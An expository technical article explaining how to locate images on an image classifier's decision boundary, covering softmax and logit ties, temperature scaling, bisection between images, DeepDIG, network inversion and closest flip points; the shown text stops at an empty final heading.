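# Finding the images on which a classifier is split evenly between two classes

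## What it means for two classes to receive equal confidence

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of categories called classes. The classes might be cat and dog, or a thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image, the network computes one score per class, converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1, and outputs the class with the highest confidence.

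An image is an equal-confidence input when two classes tie for the classifier's highest score. The set of all such images is the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes from one class to another. Researchers look for these images because they show what would have to change in a picture for its label to change. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) calls them "flip points" and gives the example of a network with the outputs "cancerous" and "noncancerous". An input that scores exactly one half has no defined prediction, and the nearest such input to a patient's data shows the smallest change that would alter the result.

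### From pixels to logits

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained cat-and-dog classifiers on colour photographs of 150 by 150 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so each photograph is a list of 67,500 numbers. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the photograph is a single point in a space of 67,500 dimensions, and a slightly altered copy is a nearby point.

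Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, split the network's computation into three stages. The first layers turn the pixel values into a shorter list of features. A weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, then gives one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits; they can be any positive or negative numbers. Last comes softmax, the function that converts logits into confidences. With zₛ for the logit of class s and pₛ for its confidence,

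pₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every confidence positive and the division makes them sum to 1.

Dividing the confidence of class s by that of class t cancels the softmax sum and leaves pₛ/pₜ = exp(zₛ − zₜ). The exponent is the logit difference, g = zₛ − zₜ, which is positive where s has the higher confidence, negative where t does, and zero exactly where the two are equal. One can therefore look for ties using g, without softmax. Yousefzadeh (2022) did so in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* because softmax never changes the order of the scores.

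The decision region of a class is the set of images on which that class has the highest logit. The boundary between s and t consists of the images that meet two conditions:

- zₛ = zₜ
- zₛ ≥ zₖ for every other class k

The full decision boundary is the union of these pieces over all pairs of classes. The second condition excludes ties between two classes that are not at the top, which Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) describe in *Dynamics to decision* as "not an active decision boundary".

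*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition, in which a point is on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one to the other. The two definitions differ where g touches zero without crossing it. Suppose the lead of cat over dog shrinks to zero at one image and grows again in every direction. The scores tie at that image, but every neighbouring image is labelled cat. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary considered this case for two-class networks and judged it extremely unlikely in practice.

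### Three ties, one of them off the boundary

Take a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox, and three images on which cat and dog have equal logits.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Sum of exponentials | Confidences | On the cat–dog boundary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4, 0) | 110.2 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | yes |
| (1, 1, −3) | 5.5 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | yes |
| (2, 2, 5) | 163.2 | 0.045, 0.045, 0.909 | no |

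The first two rows have exactly the same confidences. Each logit in the second row is 3 lower than in the first, so a factor of exp(−3) appears in both the numerator and denominator of each confidence and cancels. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, contains a short proof that two lists of logits give the same confidences if and only if they differ by the same constant in every entry.

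So the confidences don't show whether an even split comes from strong evidence for both animals or hardly any evidence for either. A grey blur could produce the same three numbers as a sharp photograph of a cat beside a dog. According to *Evidential Sparsification of Multimodal Latent Spaces in Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2020), ordinary class probabilities have one degree of freedom too few to separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

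The raw logits seem to preserve the difference, since 4 and 4 look like more than 1 and 1. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that makes this reading precise by treating exp(z) as the amount of evidence for a class. Softmax divides each amount by the total, so the prediction no longer shows whether the total was 110.2, as in the first row, or 5.5, as in the second.

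Ordinary training does not make the total meaningful, because it scores only the network's confidences. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that adding the same value to all of an image's logits does not change the softmax output, and that this value can differ from image to image. Only the differences between logits are fixed, as Panahi and colleagues also point out. Hayta and colleagues are also cautious about the total. They treat its inverse as a diagnostic of how concentrated the evidence is, not as a standard measure of ignorance, and they cite earlier work in which the uncertainty from such methods need not vanish even with unlimited training data.

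A classifier can be trained so that the common level of its logits carries information. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this spare degree of freedom to represent how typical an image is of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a conventional network of similar design. For a classifier without such training, any interpretation of the difference between logits of 4 and 4 and logits of 1 and 1 is a guess until someone has checked it against images of known quality.

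In the third row, the logit difference between cat and dog is also zero, but the classifier labels the image fox by a wide margin. Small changes to the image will change whether cat or dog comes second, but not the label. A search that only drives g to zero can end at such a point, so it also has to check the remaining classes.

### Ties among a thousand classes

Two classes can tie for the highest confidence without either being near 50%. With three classes, the two leaders can tie at any level between one third and one half. With 1,000 classes, the lower limit is 0.1%. Suppose two classes have logits of 5 and the other 998 have logits of 0. Each of the 998 receives a tiny confidence, but together they receive 77% of the total, which leaves about 11.5% for each leader. The image is still on the boundary, because "evenly split" only means that the two leading classes have equal confidence.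 Searching a 1,000-class model for images at 0.5 and 0.5 adds the requirement that all other classes be close to zero.

### Temperature, and why an even split is not a probability of one half

A confidence of 0.5 means a one in two chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidences match its accuracy. Of all the predictions a calibrated classifier makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Softmax does not guarantee calibration. Studies from 2017 onwards mostly found image networks overconfident. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer designs such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on images like those in their training data, meaning that they were right more often than their confidences implied.

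The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before softmax, with T chosen to fit held-out labelled images. A temperature above 1 flattens the confidences and one below 1 sharpens them. The logit difference becomes g/T, which is zero exactly when g is zero. At T = 2 the logits (4, 4, 0) become (2, 2, 0), with confidences of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. At T = 0.5 the confidences are 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. Cat and dog stay tied at every temperature, and the order of the classes does not change, so the image stays on the boundary.

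Calibration can thus improve greatly without moving the boundary. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.094 to 0.016. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two brain-scan classifiers that were slightly underconfident. Scaling with an average temperature of 0.62 reduced their calibration errors from about 0.07 to 0.02 or less without changing any predicted class.

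Some other corrections do move ties. Platt scaling, a method for two-class problems, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which the added number is zero. When the added number is not zero, the new ties fall where g was nonzero before the correction, and images that were tied before are no longer tied.

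Changing the temperature never breaks a tie, so the existence of a tie is not evidence about calibration. Good calibration would not settle whether to trust a confidence of 0.5 on a particular image either, because calibration is an average over many images from some source, usually photographs like those in the test set, whereas an equal-confidence image typically comes from a search. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration can make calibration worse on images far from the training data. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of artificial image corruption. This evidence is indirect, since corrupted photographs are not boundary images, but it gives little reason to trust a confidence of 0.5 on an image that a search has constructed.

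"Half likely to be right" also assumes that there is one right answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested whether calibrated confidences match the way people divide, using CIFAR-10H, which records about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. A temperature fitted to the human votes was 26 to 32% higher than one fitted to single labels. The gain in fit was small, 0.002 to 0.003 on the Brier score, a measure of squared error. People mostly agree on these photographs, so the gaps may be larger on the few that divide them. If a classifier gives cat and dog equal confidence on a picture that nine people in ten call a cat, changing the temperature cannot correct the mismatch.

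### One equation in 67,500 unknowns

For two classes, the requirement g = 0 is a single equation. The solutions of one equation typically form a curve in a plane, a surface in ordinary space, and a 67,499-dimensional surface in a space of 67,500 dimensions. The condition that no other class scores higher removes parts of this surface but does not normally reduce its dimension. Yousefzadeh notes that there are usually infinitely many such points, and two of them need not look alike. One may be a double exposure of a cat and a dog, and another may be coloured static.

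These images are abundant, but an image drawn at random will practically never lie on the surface, because the surface has no thickness. Guan and Loew thought a random search for images with confidence near 0.5 would be very difficult in so many dimensions, and a random search for images confidently classified as cats or dogs hardly easier. Pixel values in stored images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an exact tie will usually fall between two of these values. In practice, a search stops when g is close enough to zero.

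Every method therefore needs a second criterion to pick out one solution. It can look for the tie on a given line between two images, the tie nearest to a given image, or a tie among images that look realistic. The criterion strongly affects what the result looks like, but it may not narrow the choice to a single image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out, for example, that although the smallest distance to the boundary is unique, several images may lie at that distance.

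A classifier needs to learn only what separates its classes, and it will assign confidences even to static. Methods that require realistic images therefore rely on a generative model, a network that has learned to produce such images from noise or from a compact list of numbers called the latent code. A search that varies the latent code instead of the pixels can stay mostly among images that resemble photographs.

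An equal-confidence image differs from an adversarial example, which is an image that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier mislabels it. An adversarial example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier may give the wrong label high confidence. An equal-confidence image lies on the boundary and need not resemble any particular original. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Guan and Loew, for example, call their points near 0.5 "adversarial examples", although the ones they show look like mixed cat and dog photographs.

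### The width of the uncertain zone

The images on which a classifier is noticeably unsure form a layer around the boundary, which can be very thin. When only two classes have appreciable confidence, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the logit difference g, p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Confidence is 0.5 at g = 0, 0.9 at g = 2.2 and 0.99 at g = 4.6. It changes fastest at the tie, where a step of 0.1 in g moves it by about 2.5 percentage points.

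The distance in image space over which g changes by 4.6 depends on the classifier. Panahi and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds, each with spread σ in every direction, whose centres lie a distance d apart. For the best possible classifier, g equals d/σ² times the distance from the plane midway between the centres. The zone in which neither class reaches 0.99 is then about 9.2σ²/d wide. It takes up about 9% of the gap between the centres when they are 10σ apart, and 1% when they are 30σ apart. In this model the uncertain zone shrinks quickly as the classes separate, but the percentages do not apply to photographs, which do not form round clouds.

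Temperature also changes the width. At T = 0.62, the average for the brain-scan classifiers, confidence reaches 0.99 at an original g of about 2.8 instead of 4.6, while the tie does not move. Someone who follows a path from a cat to a dog in coarse steps may go from 0.99 cat to 0.99 dog without seeing any image on which the classifier looks uncertain.

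## Searching along a line between two images

The easiest way to find an equal-confidence image starts from two images that the classifier already labels differently, say a cat photograph a and a dog photograph b of the same size. Mixing them pixel by pixel gives

x(λ) = (1 − λ)a + λb,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the blend is the cat, at λ = 1 it is the dog, and at λ = 0.3 the cat contributes 70% of every pixel and the dog 30%. These blends form the straight segment between a and b, so a search over 67,500 numbers becomes a search over one. Every blend is also a valid image, because an average of two pixel values between 0 and 255 is itself between 0 and 255.

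### Why the line must cross a boundary, and which one

A neural network's logits change continuously with its input, and therefore with λ. The logit difference g between cat and dog is positive at a and negative at b, so it must be zero somewhere on the line between them. If cat and dog are the only classes, that point is on the decision boundary.

With more than two classes, cat and dog must still tie somewhere on the line, but a third class may score higher there. Suppose the logits along the line are 10 − 10λ for cat, 10λ for dog and a constant 7 for fox. Cat and dog tie at λ = 0.5 with 5 each, but fox scores higher than both. The label is cat up to λ = 0.3, fox from 0.3 to 0.7, and dog after that, so the line crosses the cat–fox and fox–dog boundaries but never the cat–dog boundary. The only guarantee is that the line leaves the cat region somewhere, and that cat ties with some other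 class for the highest score at that point.

A line can also cross the same boundary more than once. Between a cat and a dog in a two-class model, g might change sign three or five times; the number is always odd if the ends have different labels. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) shows a straight line between two images of the same class that passes through four other regions. On the ImageNet networks of that time, a blend of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, so roughly one blend in five received a different label. A blend of five or more images usually left the region. There is little reason to expect blends of a cat and a dog to avoid other classes more often.

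### Bisection step by step

Bisection closes in on a tie by repeatedly halving the segment:

1. Start with one end that the classifier labels s and one that it labels t.
2. Classify the midpoint.
3. If the confidences in s and t differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and no other class scores higher, stop.
4. If the midpoint's label is s, let it replace the s end. If the label is t, let it replace the t end. Go back to step 2.
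5. If the midpoint's label is some third class, the search has failed for this pair of images.

Suppose that only cat and dog matter and that g falls evenly from 12 at the cat to −8 at the dog, a total change of 20. The tie is then at λ = 0.6, and the search begins like this:

| Midpoint | λ | g | Confidence in cat | Segment that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 to 1 |
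| 2 | 0.75 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.59375 | 0.125 | 0.531 | 0.59375 to 0.625 |

The nth midpoint is at most 1/2ⁿ from the tie, so the size of g there is at most 20/2ⁿ. Close to a tie, the gap between the two confidences is about half the size of g. The gap is therefore below 0.0001 when the size of g is below 0.0002, which is guaranteed once 2ⁿ exceeds 100,000. Since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, 17 halvings are always enough. With the tie at exactly 0.6, the 15th midpoint is already close enough. If g changed by 40 along the line instead of 20, one more halving would be needed to guarantee the same gap.

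The alternative is to walk along the line in equal steps and keep the blend closest to a tie. Guan and Loew give this procedure with a step of 1/256. On the line above, that step could leave the confidence about 0.01 away from one half, and matching the tolerance of 0.0001 would take about 50,000 steps. Guan and Loew point out that binary search, another name for bisection, reduces the computation from an amount proportional to 1/ε, for a step of size ε, to one proportional to log(1/ε). An advantage of stepping is that it reveals every crossing wider than a step, while bisection returns a single crossing and doesn't show whether there are others.

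Some versions stop when the remaining segment is short enough, regardless of the confidences. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025), which works with health records and other tabular data instead of images, proves that this version reaches the boundary between two classes. If the starting points are a distance D apart and the tolerance is ε, the number of halvings is log₂(D/ε), rounded down, plus one, which is again 17 for points 100 units apart and a tolerance of 0.001. The count does not depend on how steeply g changes, but a short segment does not guarantee nearly equal confidences. The proof assumes there are only two classes, so the failure in step 5 cannot arise.

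If any boundary will do, the search can continue after a midpoint gets a third label. For example, if the midpoint between a cat and a dog is classified as a fox, the ends of each half of the segment still have different labels, so bisecting either half will lead to some boundary. Lee and colleagues needed inputs near the boundary, whatever the classes, so they kept whichever pair of differently labelled inputs straddled it. Step 5 is a failure only when the goal is a tie between s and t in particular.

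Most of these halvings make no visible difference to the image. Two stored images differ by at most 255 brightness levels in any pixel, so after eight halvings the two ends differ by less than one level everywhere. Later halvings can be represented only with fractional pixel values. Rounding those values to save an ordinary image file can break the tie, so anyone who wants to reuse the image needs to keep the fractions.

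### A double exposure of both objects

Bisection between two photographs produces an overlay of the two. At λ = 0.6, the dog is slightly more solid than the cat, but both animals and their backgrounds are half-transparent, and no animal in the image is between a cat and a dog.

This limits what the tie can show about how the classifier recognizes cats. The tie shows how much of one photograph has to be laid over another before the label changes, and that amount may depend on things unrelated to cats or dogs. If a high-contrast dog is laid over a pale cat, the label could change to dog at a small λ because the dog's edges remain visible. Pictures like this are also unlike anything the classifier was trained on, unless its training included blends, and people often fail to label such blends as either animal.

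Guan and Loew mention another drawback, that the number of ties depends on how many real images are available. The number is hardly a problem for their data, because their training set had about 1,024 cats and 1,024 dogs, which can form over a million pairs, each with at least one tie between them. Variety is a more serious limit, since every tie is a weighted average of two training photographs. Guan and Loew see some merit in this, because lines between real images sample the part of the boundary close to the data. The ends of each line are real photographs, but when they are far apart, the tie between them can still be far from any real photograph.

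Both problems, the third class and the double exposure, become smaller if the ends of the segment are close together. One way to avoid the double exposure is to blend the latent codes of a generative model instead of the pixels. Another is to construct two nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently and bisect between them.

### DeepDIG

Karimi, Derr and Tang proposed a method of this kind, DeepDIG (Deep Decision boundary Instance Generation), in 2019. The conference version is *Decision Boundaries of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The method uses two autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. Autoencoders are usually trained only to reproduce the image faithfully, but DeepDIG also trains them to change the label the classifier gives it.

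Autoencoder A₁ learns from images x of class s. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has the form

L₁ = D(x, A₁(x)) + α₁ · C(A₁(x), t).

D is the reconstruction error, which is small when the output resembles the input. C is a penalty that is small when the classifier assigns the output to class t; the standard choice is −log pₜ. The weight α₁ sets the trade-off between resembling the input and changing the label. The classifier stays fixed throughout. If training succeeds, x′ = A₁(x) still looks like a cat, but the classifier labels it dog.

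Autoencoder A₂ then takes x′ as its input and learns to bring it back:

L₂ = D(x′, A₂(x′)) + α₂ · C(A₂(x′), s).

Its output x″ = A₂(x′) resembles x′, but the classifier labels it cat again. The last step is to bisect between x″ and x′, as described above.

The original photograph x and its altered copy x′ also have different labels, so one could bisect between them without A₂. A₂ probably helps because both ends of the segment have then been through an autoencoder. Autoencoders tend to blur images, so a line from x to x′ would run from a sharp image to a blurred one, whereas x″ and x′ share most of their defects.

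Close ends make the blend look better because averaging two nearly identical pictures of a cat gives a picture of one cat. They also make a third class less likely to appear between them. Suppose the dog logit exceeds the fox logit by m at x′, and the difference between these logits can change by at most L per unit of distance. The fox logit then cannot exceed the dog logit within a distance of m/L, so if x″ is nearer than that, no midpoint on the segment can be classified as fox. The saving in computation is minor by comparison. If g changes by 0.5 between the ends instead of 20, the number of halvings guaranteed to be enough falls from 17 to 12.

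DeepDIG requires a lot of training before the bisection begins, because each ordered pair of classes needs its own two autoencoders. Covering every pair in both directions takes 180 networks for ten classes and almost two million for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Plain bisection needs no training, and it can work on a classifier that only returns labels. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepDIG among the few methods that find the boundary without gradients, the derivatives that show how the output responds to each input value. DeepDIG's final bisection needs no gradients, but training an autoencoder on the penalty C ordinarily uses the classifier's gradients.

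### Simpler ways to choose the ends

DeepDIG's autoencoders are worth training only if simpler ways of choosing the segment's ends work less well. One is to pair training images of s and t at random, as Guan and Loew did. Another is to pair the images whose features are closest together, in the hope that a shorter segment is less likely to pass through a third class.

However, the segment between two images with similar features can still be long, because the line runs through pixel space. For example, a photograph of a brown dog on grass and one of a brown cat on a sofa may have similar features in the network's last layer but very different pixels.

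How well these searches do depends on their goal. If the goal is a tie between s and t, a search that runs into a third class has failed, although it has still found a boundary. Any line between two images with different labels crosses at least one boundary, and a line that passes through a third class, such as fox, crosses at least two.

Success in this sense also doesn't depend on how the picture looks. A smear of colour would count as much as a convincing cat, as long as the classifier gave the two classes equal confidence. Someone has to look at DeepDIG's ties to judge whether they look better than double exposures.

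### A reproduction, and larger networks

Thomas Walker independently tried to reproduce the method in the web article *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, which has the same title as the 2019 paper. He found that DeepDIG could locate ties on some simple datasets but was very sensitive to the weight on the change of label. If the weight is too low, the autoencoder copies its input and the label never changes, so bisection lacks two ends with different labels. If it is too high, the resulting ties bunch together and no longer represent the whole boundary. This bunching would be expected, because when the loss puts relatively little weight on resemblance, the autoencoder can satisfy C by producing much the same image for every input. Walker's work supports the idea behind DeepDIG, but he gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

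Recent work on larger networks still uses bisection but finds the endpoints of the line in other ways. Lee and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and language transformers to test whether a network can be divided into smaller parts that behave the same way near the boundary. They started from inputs whose label had already changed.

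In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched from a single image instead of between two. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two large networks, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, and looked for directions in which the boundary was close to each image. They then drew 100 random directions from the space that these spanned and used binary search along each one. Unlike a blend of two images, a line of this kind can leave the range of valid pixel values before it reaches the boundary, so they kept only the boundary points inside that range. They found such points along at least 40% of the directions for normally trained networks and at least 60% for networks that had also trained on adversarial examples.

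They also found that the boundary between two test images was less curved, on average, than the boundary between a test image and an adversarial one. The choice of ends therefore affects which part of the boundary a search samples, as well as how the result looks. DeepDIG's ends are slightly altered images that change the classifier's label, so its ties may come from a more curved part of the boundary than those from random pairs. Karimi, Derr and Tang used their ties to measure the boundary's complexity, and ties from another search could give a different measurement, even on the same network.

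Morasso and colleagues use boundary points as references for attribution maps. An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to a decision by comparing the image with a neutral reference, often a black picture. But a classifier may score one class much higher than the other even for a black picture, so they search for a reference on the boundary, where the two scores are equal. They tested this only on synthetic data. With photographs, plain bisection would produce a reference that overlays two pictures, and the map would then measure the difference between a cat and a picture that already partly shows that cat.

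## Computing the nearest equal-confidence image

A search along the line between two images can find only the equal-confidence images on that line. If the classifier's gradients are available, a search can instead start from a single image and move in any direction, so it can look for the nearest equal-confidence image. The first such methods, from around 1990, had the simpler aim of moving an input to any equal-confidence image.

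### Network inversion

Network inversion keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the network gives a chosen output. In *Classification boundaries and gradients of trained multilayer perceptrons*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1990) applied it to two-class networks with a single output p between 0 and 1. They set the target to one half, so the network was evenly split between the two classes on every input they found. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) trace the inversion algorithm to Williams, and to Linden and Kindermann, who discovered it independently.

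Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003), in *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, describe the procedure:

1. Freeze the weights and pick a random starting input.
2. Run the network and compare p with 0.5.
3. Pass the error back through the layers, as in training, but all the way to the input.
4. Move the input a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and go back to step 2 until the error is close to zero.

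For the squared error ½(p − 0.5)², one step is

x ← x − η(p − 0.5)∇p,

where η is a small step size and ∇p is the gradient of p with respect to the input. The step lowers p when it is above one half and raises it when it is below. Since p is the sigmoid of the logit difference g, ∇p equals p(1 − p)∇g. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999, so the search barely moves if it starts from a confident input. Driving g to zero instead of p to one half removes this factor.

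Hwang's group wanted ties as a source of training data. Hwang, Atlas and Marks (1990), in *Neural Network Research at the University of Washington*, illustrate why with the problem of finding an unknown point between 0 and 1 by asking whether chosen numbers lie to its left or right. N random questions narrow the point's location to an interval about 1/N long. Bisection narrows it to about 1/2ᴺ, so ten questions leave an interval of about a thousandth instead of a tenth. For a classifier with many input variables, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1991), in *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons*, used each tie and the gradient there to place a pair of new inputs. An oracle, meaning any source of correct labels, labeled the pair, and they trained the network on the result.

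This is useful when labels are hard to obtain. Saad and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a pilot could eject safely, given eight flight parameters. Each label came from a simulation that took about four seconds, and simulating all combinations at a reasonable resolution would have taken about 35 years. For photographs, a person would usually provide the labels, and could not give a useful one for an image that looked like static.

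Inversion from a random start returns whichever tie the search happens to reach. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the input closest to a chosen reference point, among all inputs that give the required output and stay within set limits. They also showed why adding a distance penalty to the inversion error isn't enough. For example, if a single input x starts at 0 and g = 4 − x, the tie is at x = 4. Minimising g² + λx² gives x = 4/(1 + λ), so with λ = 0.1 the search stops at 3.64, short of the tie. A smaller λ brings the result closer to the tie, but in a network with many inputs the penalty may then be too weak to keep the search from settling on a tie far from the nearest one.

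### The closest flip point problem

Twenty years later, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary posed the same kind of problem for the boundary between two classes s and t. Given an image x, they sought the image x̂ on that boundary that minimises the distance ‖x̂ − x‖. As before, the logits of s and t must be equal at x̂, and no other class may score higher. Every pixel value of x̂ must also lie in the valid range, such as 0 to 255.

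The solution is the closest flip point. They used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, though a different distance measure can change which tie is nearest. In their image experiments, they did not enforce the pixel limits during the search, but they checked them afterwards and found no violations.

With ten classes, an image has nine such problems, one for each class other than the one the network chose. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solved all nine for a handwritten 8 that their network had labelled 3 with 98% confidence. The network's input was a list of 100 wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns of different widths, so they measured distances between these lists. The nearest tie, between 3 and 8, was 0.16 away, the next, between 3 and 5, was 0.56 away, and the farthest, between 3 and 4, was 2.16 away.

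The problem is hard because it is non-convex. In a convex problem, every point on the segment between two permitted points is also permitted, and a search that can no longer improve locally has found the best solution. Ties usually lie on a curved surface, so the midpoint of two ties is usually not a tie. A search can then stop at a local minimum, a tie that is closer to the image than neighbouring ties but is not the closest. Suppose that, along a single axis, one tie is 2 units to the left of the image and another is 5 units to the right. If g at first rises to the left and falls to the right, a search that follows the slope downward will go right and stop at the farther tie.

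Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared their own homotopy method with solvers from NLopt, IPOPT and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox. Some of these solvers were interior-point methods, which approach the limits set by inequality conditions from the inside. A homotopy method solves an easy version of the problem and gradually changes it into the real one. Theirs first changes the constants added to the logits so that the starting image is a tie, and adjusts the network's activation functions so that the gradients do not vanish. It then restores the original network in up to ten stages, searching at each stage for the nearest tie, starting from the one found at the previous stage.

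The solvers almost always reached the same point, though for fewer than 5% of images the interior-point methods found a closer tie than the others. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on the choice of solver. It is weaker evidence that the ties are the closest ones, because the searches all began at or near the original image and could have converged to the same local minimum. The distance to any tie is an upper limit on the distance to the closest one, so missing the closest tie can only make the measured distance too large.

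Proving that no closer tie exists is much harder than finding a candidate. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs), checking that no image within a given distance changes the label is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found candidates in less than a second per image on a 2017 laptop, but their networks were small. They compared solvers on 200-number inputs partly because this made the true minimum easier to find, so the solvers might agree less often on a network that takes tens of thousands of pixel values.

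### Estimating the distance from the gradient

A quicker approach treats g as if it were linear around the image. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g · δ.

To reach a tie, ∇g · δ has to equal −g(x). A change of a given length has the largest effect when it is parallel to the gradient, and the effect is then the length of the gradient times the length of the change. The shortest change that reaches zero therefore has the length

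|g(x)| / ‖∇g‖,

and it points along the gradient if g is negative and against it if g is positive.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and g = 3a + 4b − 5. At (3, 4), g is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the distance to the nearest point where g = 0 is 20/5 = 4. Moving 4 units against the gradient changes the image by (−2.4, −3.2) and gives (0.6, 0.8), where g = 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. The answer is exact because this g is linear.

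The estimate has to use g rather than the confidence p, because at g = 20, p is so close to 1 that its gradient has almost vanished. Dividing p − 0.5 by the length of ∇p then gives a distance of nearly 50 million instead of 4. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, where gradients that nearly vanished far from the boundary made a gradient-based distance measurement much less effective at points away from the training data.

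*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact formula for the distance to the tie in a chosen direction. For a positive g and a step against the gradient, the distance is (g + R)/‖∇g‖, where the remainder R is the part of the change in g that the linear approximation leaves out. If g is 20 and at first falls by 20 per unit, the linear estimate of the distance is 1. If g soon levels off and falls by an average of only 1 per unit, the tie is 20 units away and R is 380, or 19 times g.

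Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found errors of this size when they tested the linear estimate on a network with 12 hidden layers, trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network received 200 wavelet coefficients per image and labelled 84.05% of test images correctly. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimated distance was too small by a factor of about 2. For images further away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. Such errors would make the classifier look much easier to fool than it is.

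Searching along the gradient's direction for the actual crossing, for example by bisection, gave much better results. The crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point found. For 7% of images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

The crossing gives a good estimate of the distance to the nearest tie, but it may be a different image. The angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest flip point tended to be larger for images farther from the boundary. On a flat boundary, a line 19 degrees off the shortest route is only 6% longer, but the point where it meets the boundary is separated from the nearest tie by about a third of the shortest distance. Results on larger networks also suggest that many ties are nearly as close as the nearest one. As Paiton and colleagues added more directions to their search set, the distance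 to the boundary rose smoothly, with most of the increase in the first few. The crossing is enough for measuring robustness, but studying how the nearest tie differs from the original requires solving the full problem.

That difference may be very hard to see, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note of a misclassified ship and its closest flip point, shown side by side in their earlier work on ships and planes. The flip point looks like one ordinary photograph rather than a double exposure. It closely resembles an adversarial example, because a tiny further step would change the label.

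### Retraining on flip points

Like Hwang's group, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary proposed to improve classifiers by training them on ties. Instead of using an oracle, they give each flip point the correct label of the image where the search started. If the network already classifies that image correctly, training on the flip point pushes the boundary further from the image. If the network misclassifies the image, training on the flip point helps correct the error. Reusing the label is reasonable as long as the flip point still looks like the original image.

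In their work on ships and planes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary claim that accuracy can rise from 84.05% to near 95% if the network trains on flip points "or by using more wavelet coefficients". They do not separate the two causes or report an experiment to support the claim. More coefficients alone do not seem to be enough, because their earlier ship-plane network used 2,304 of them and reached only 84.2%, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

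The measured improvement is much smaller. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary added one flip point for each training mistake on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%. The model classified about 40 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, and some of the gain could be ordinary variation between training runs.

There is stronger evidence from training that images near the boundary are informative. Networks trained on the 9,463 digits closest to their flip points reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with an average of 96.2% for the same number of random digits and 90.6% for the same number of digits farthest from their flip points. But finding the closest digits requires a trained network, so the selection saves time only when someone retrains a model.

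### Root-finding with error bounds

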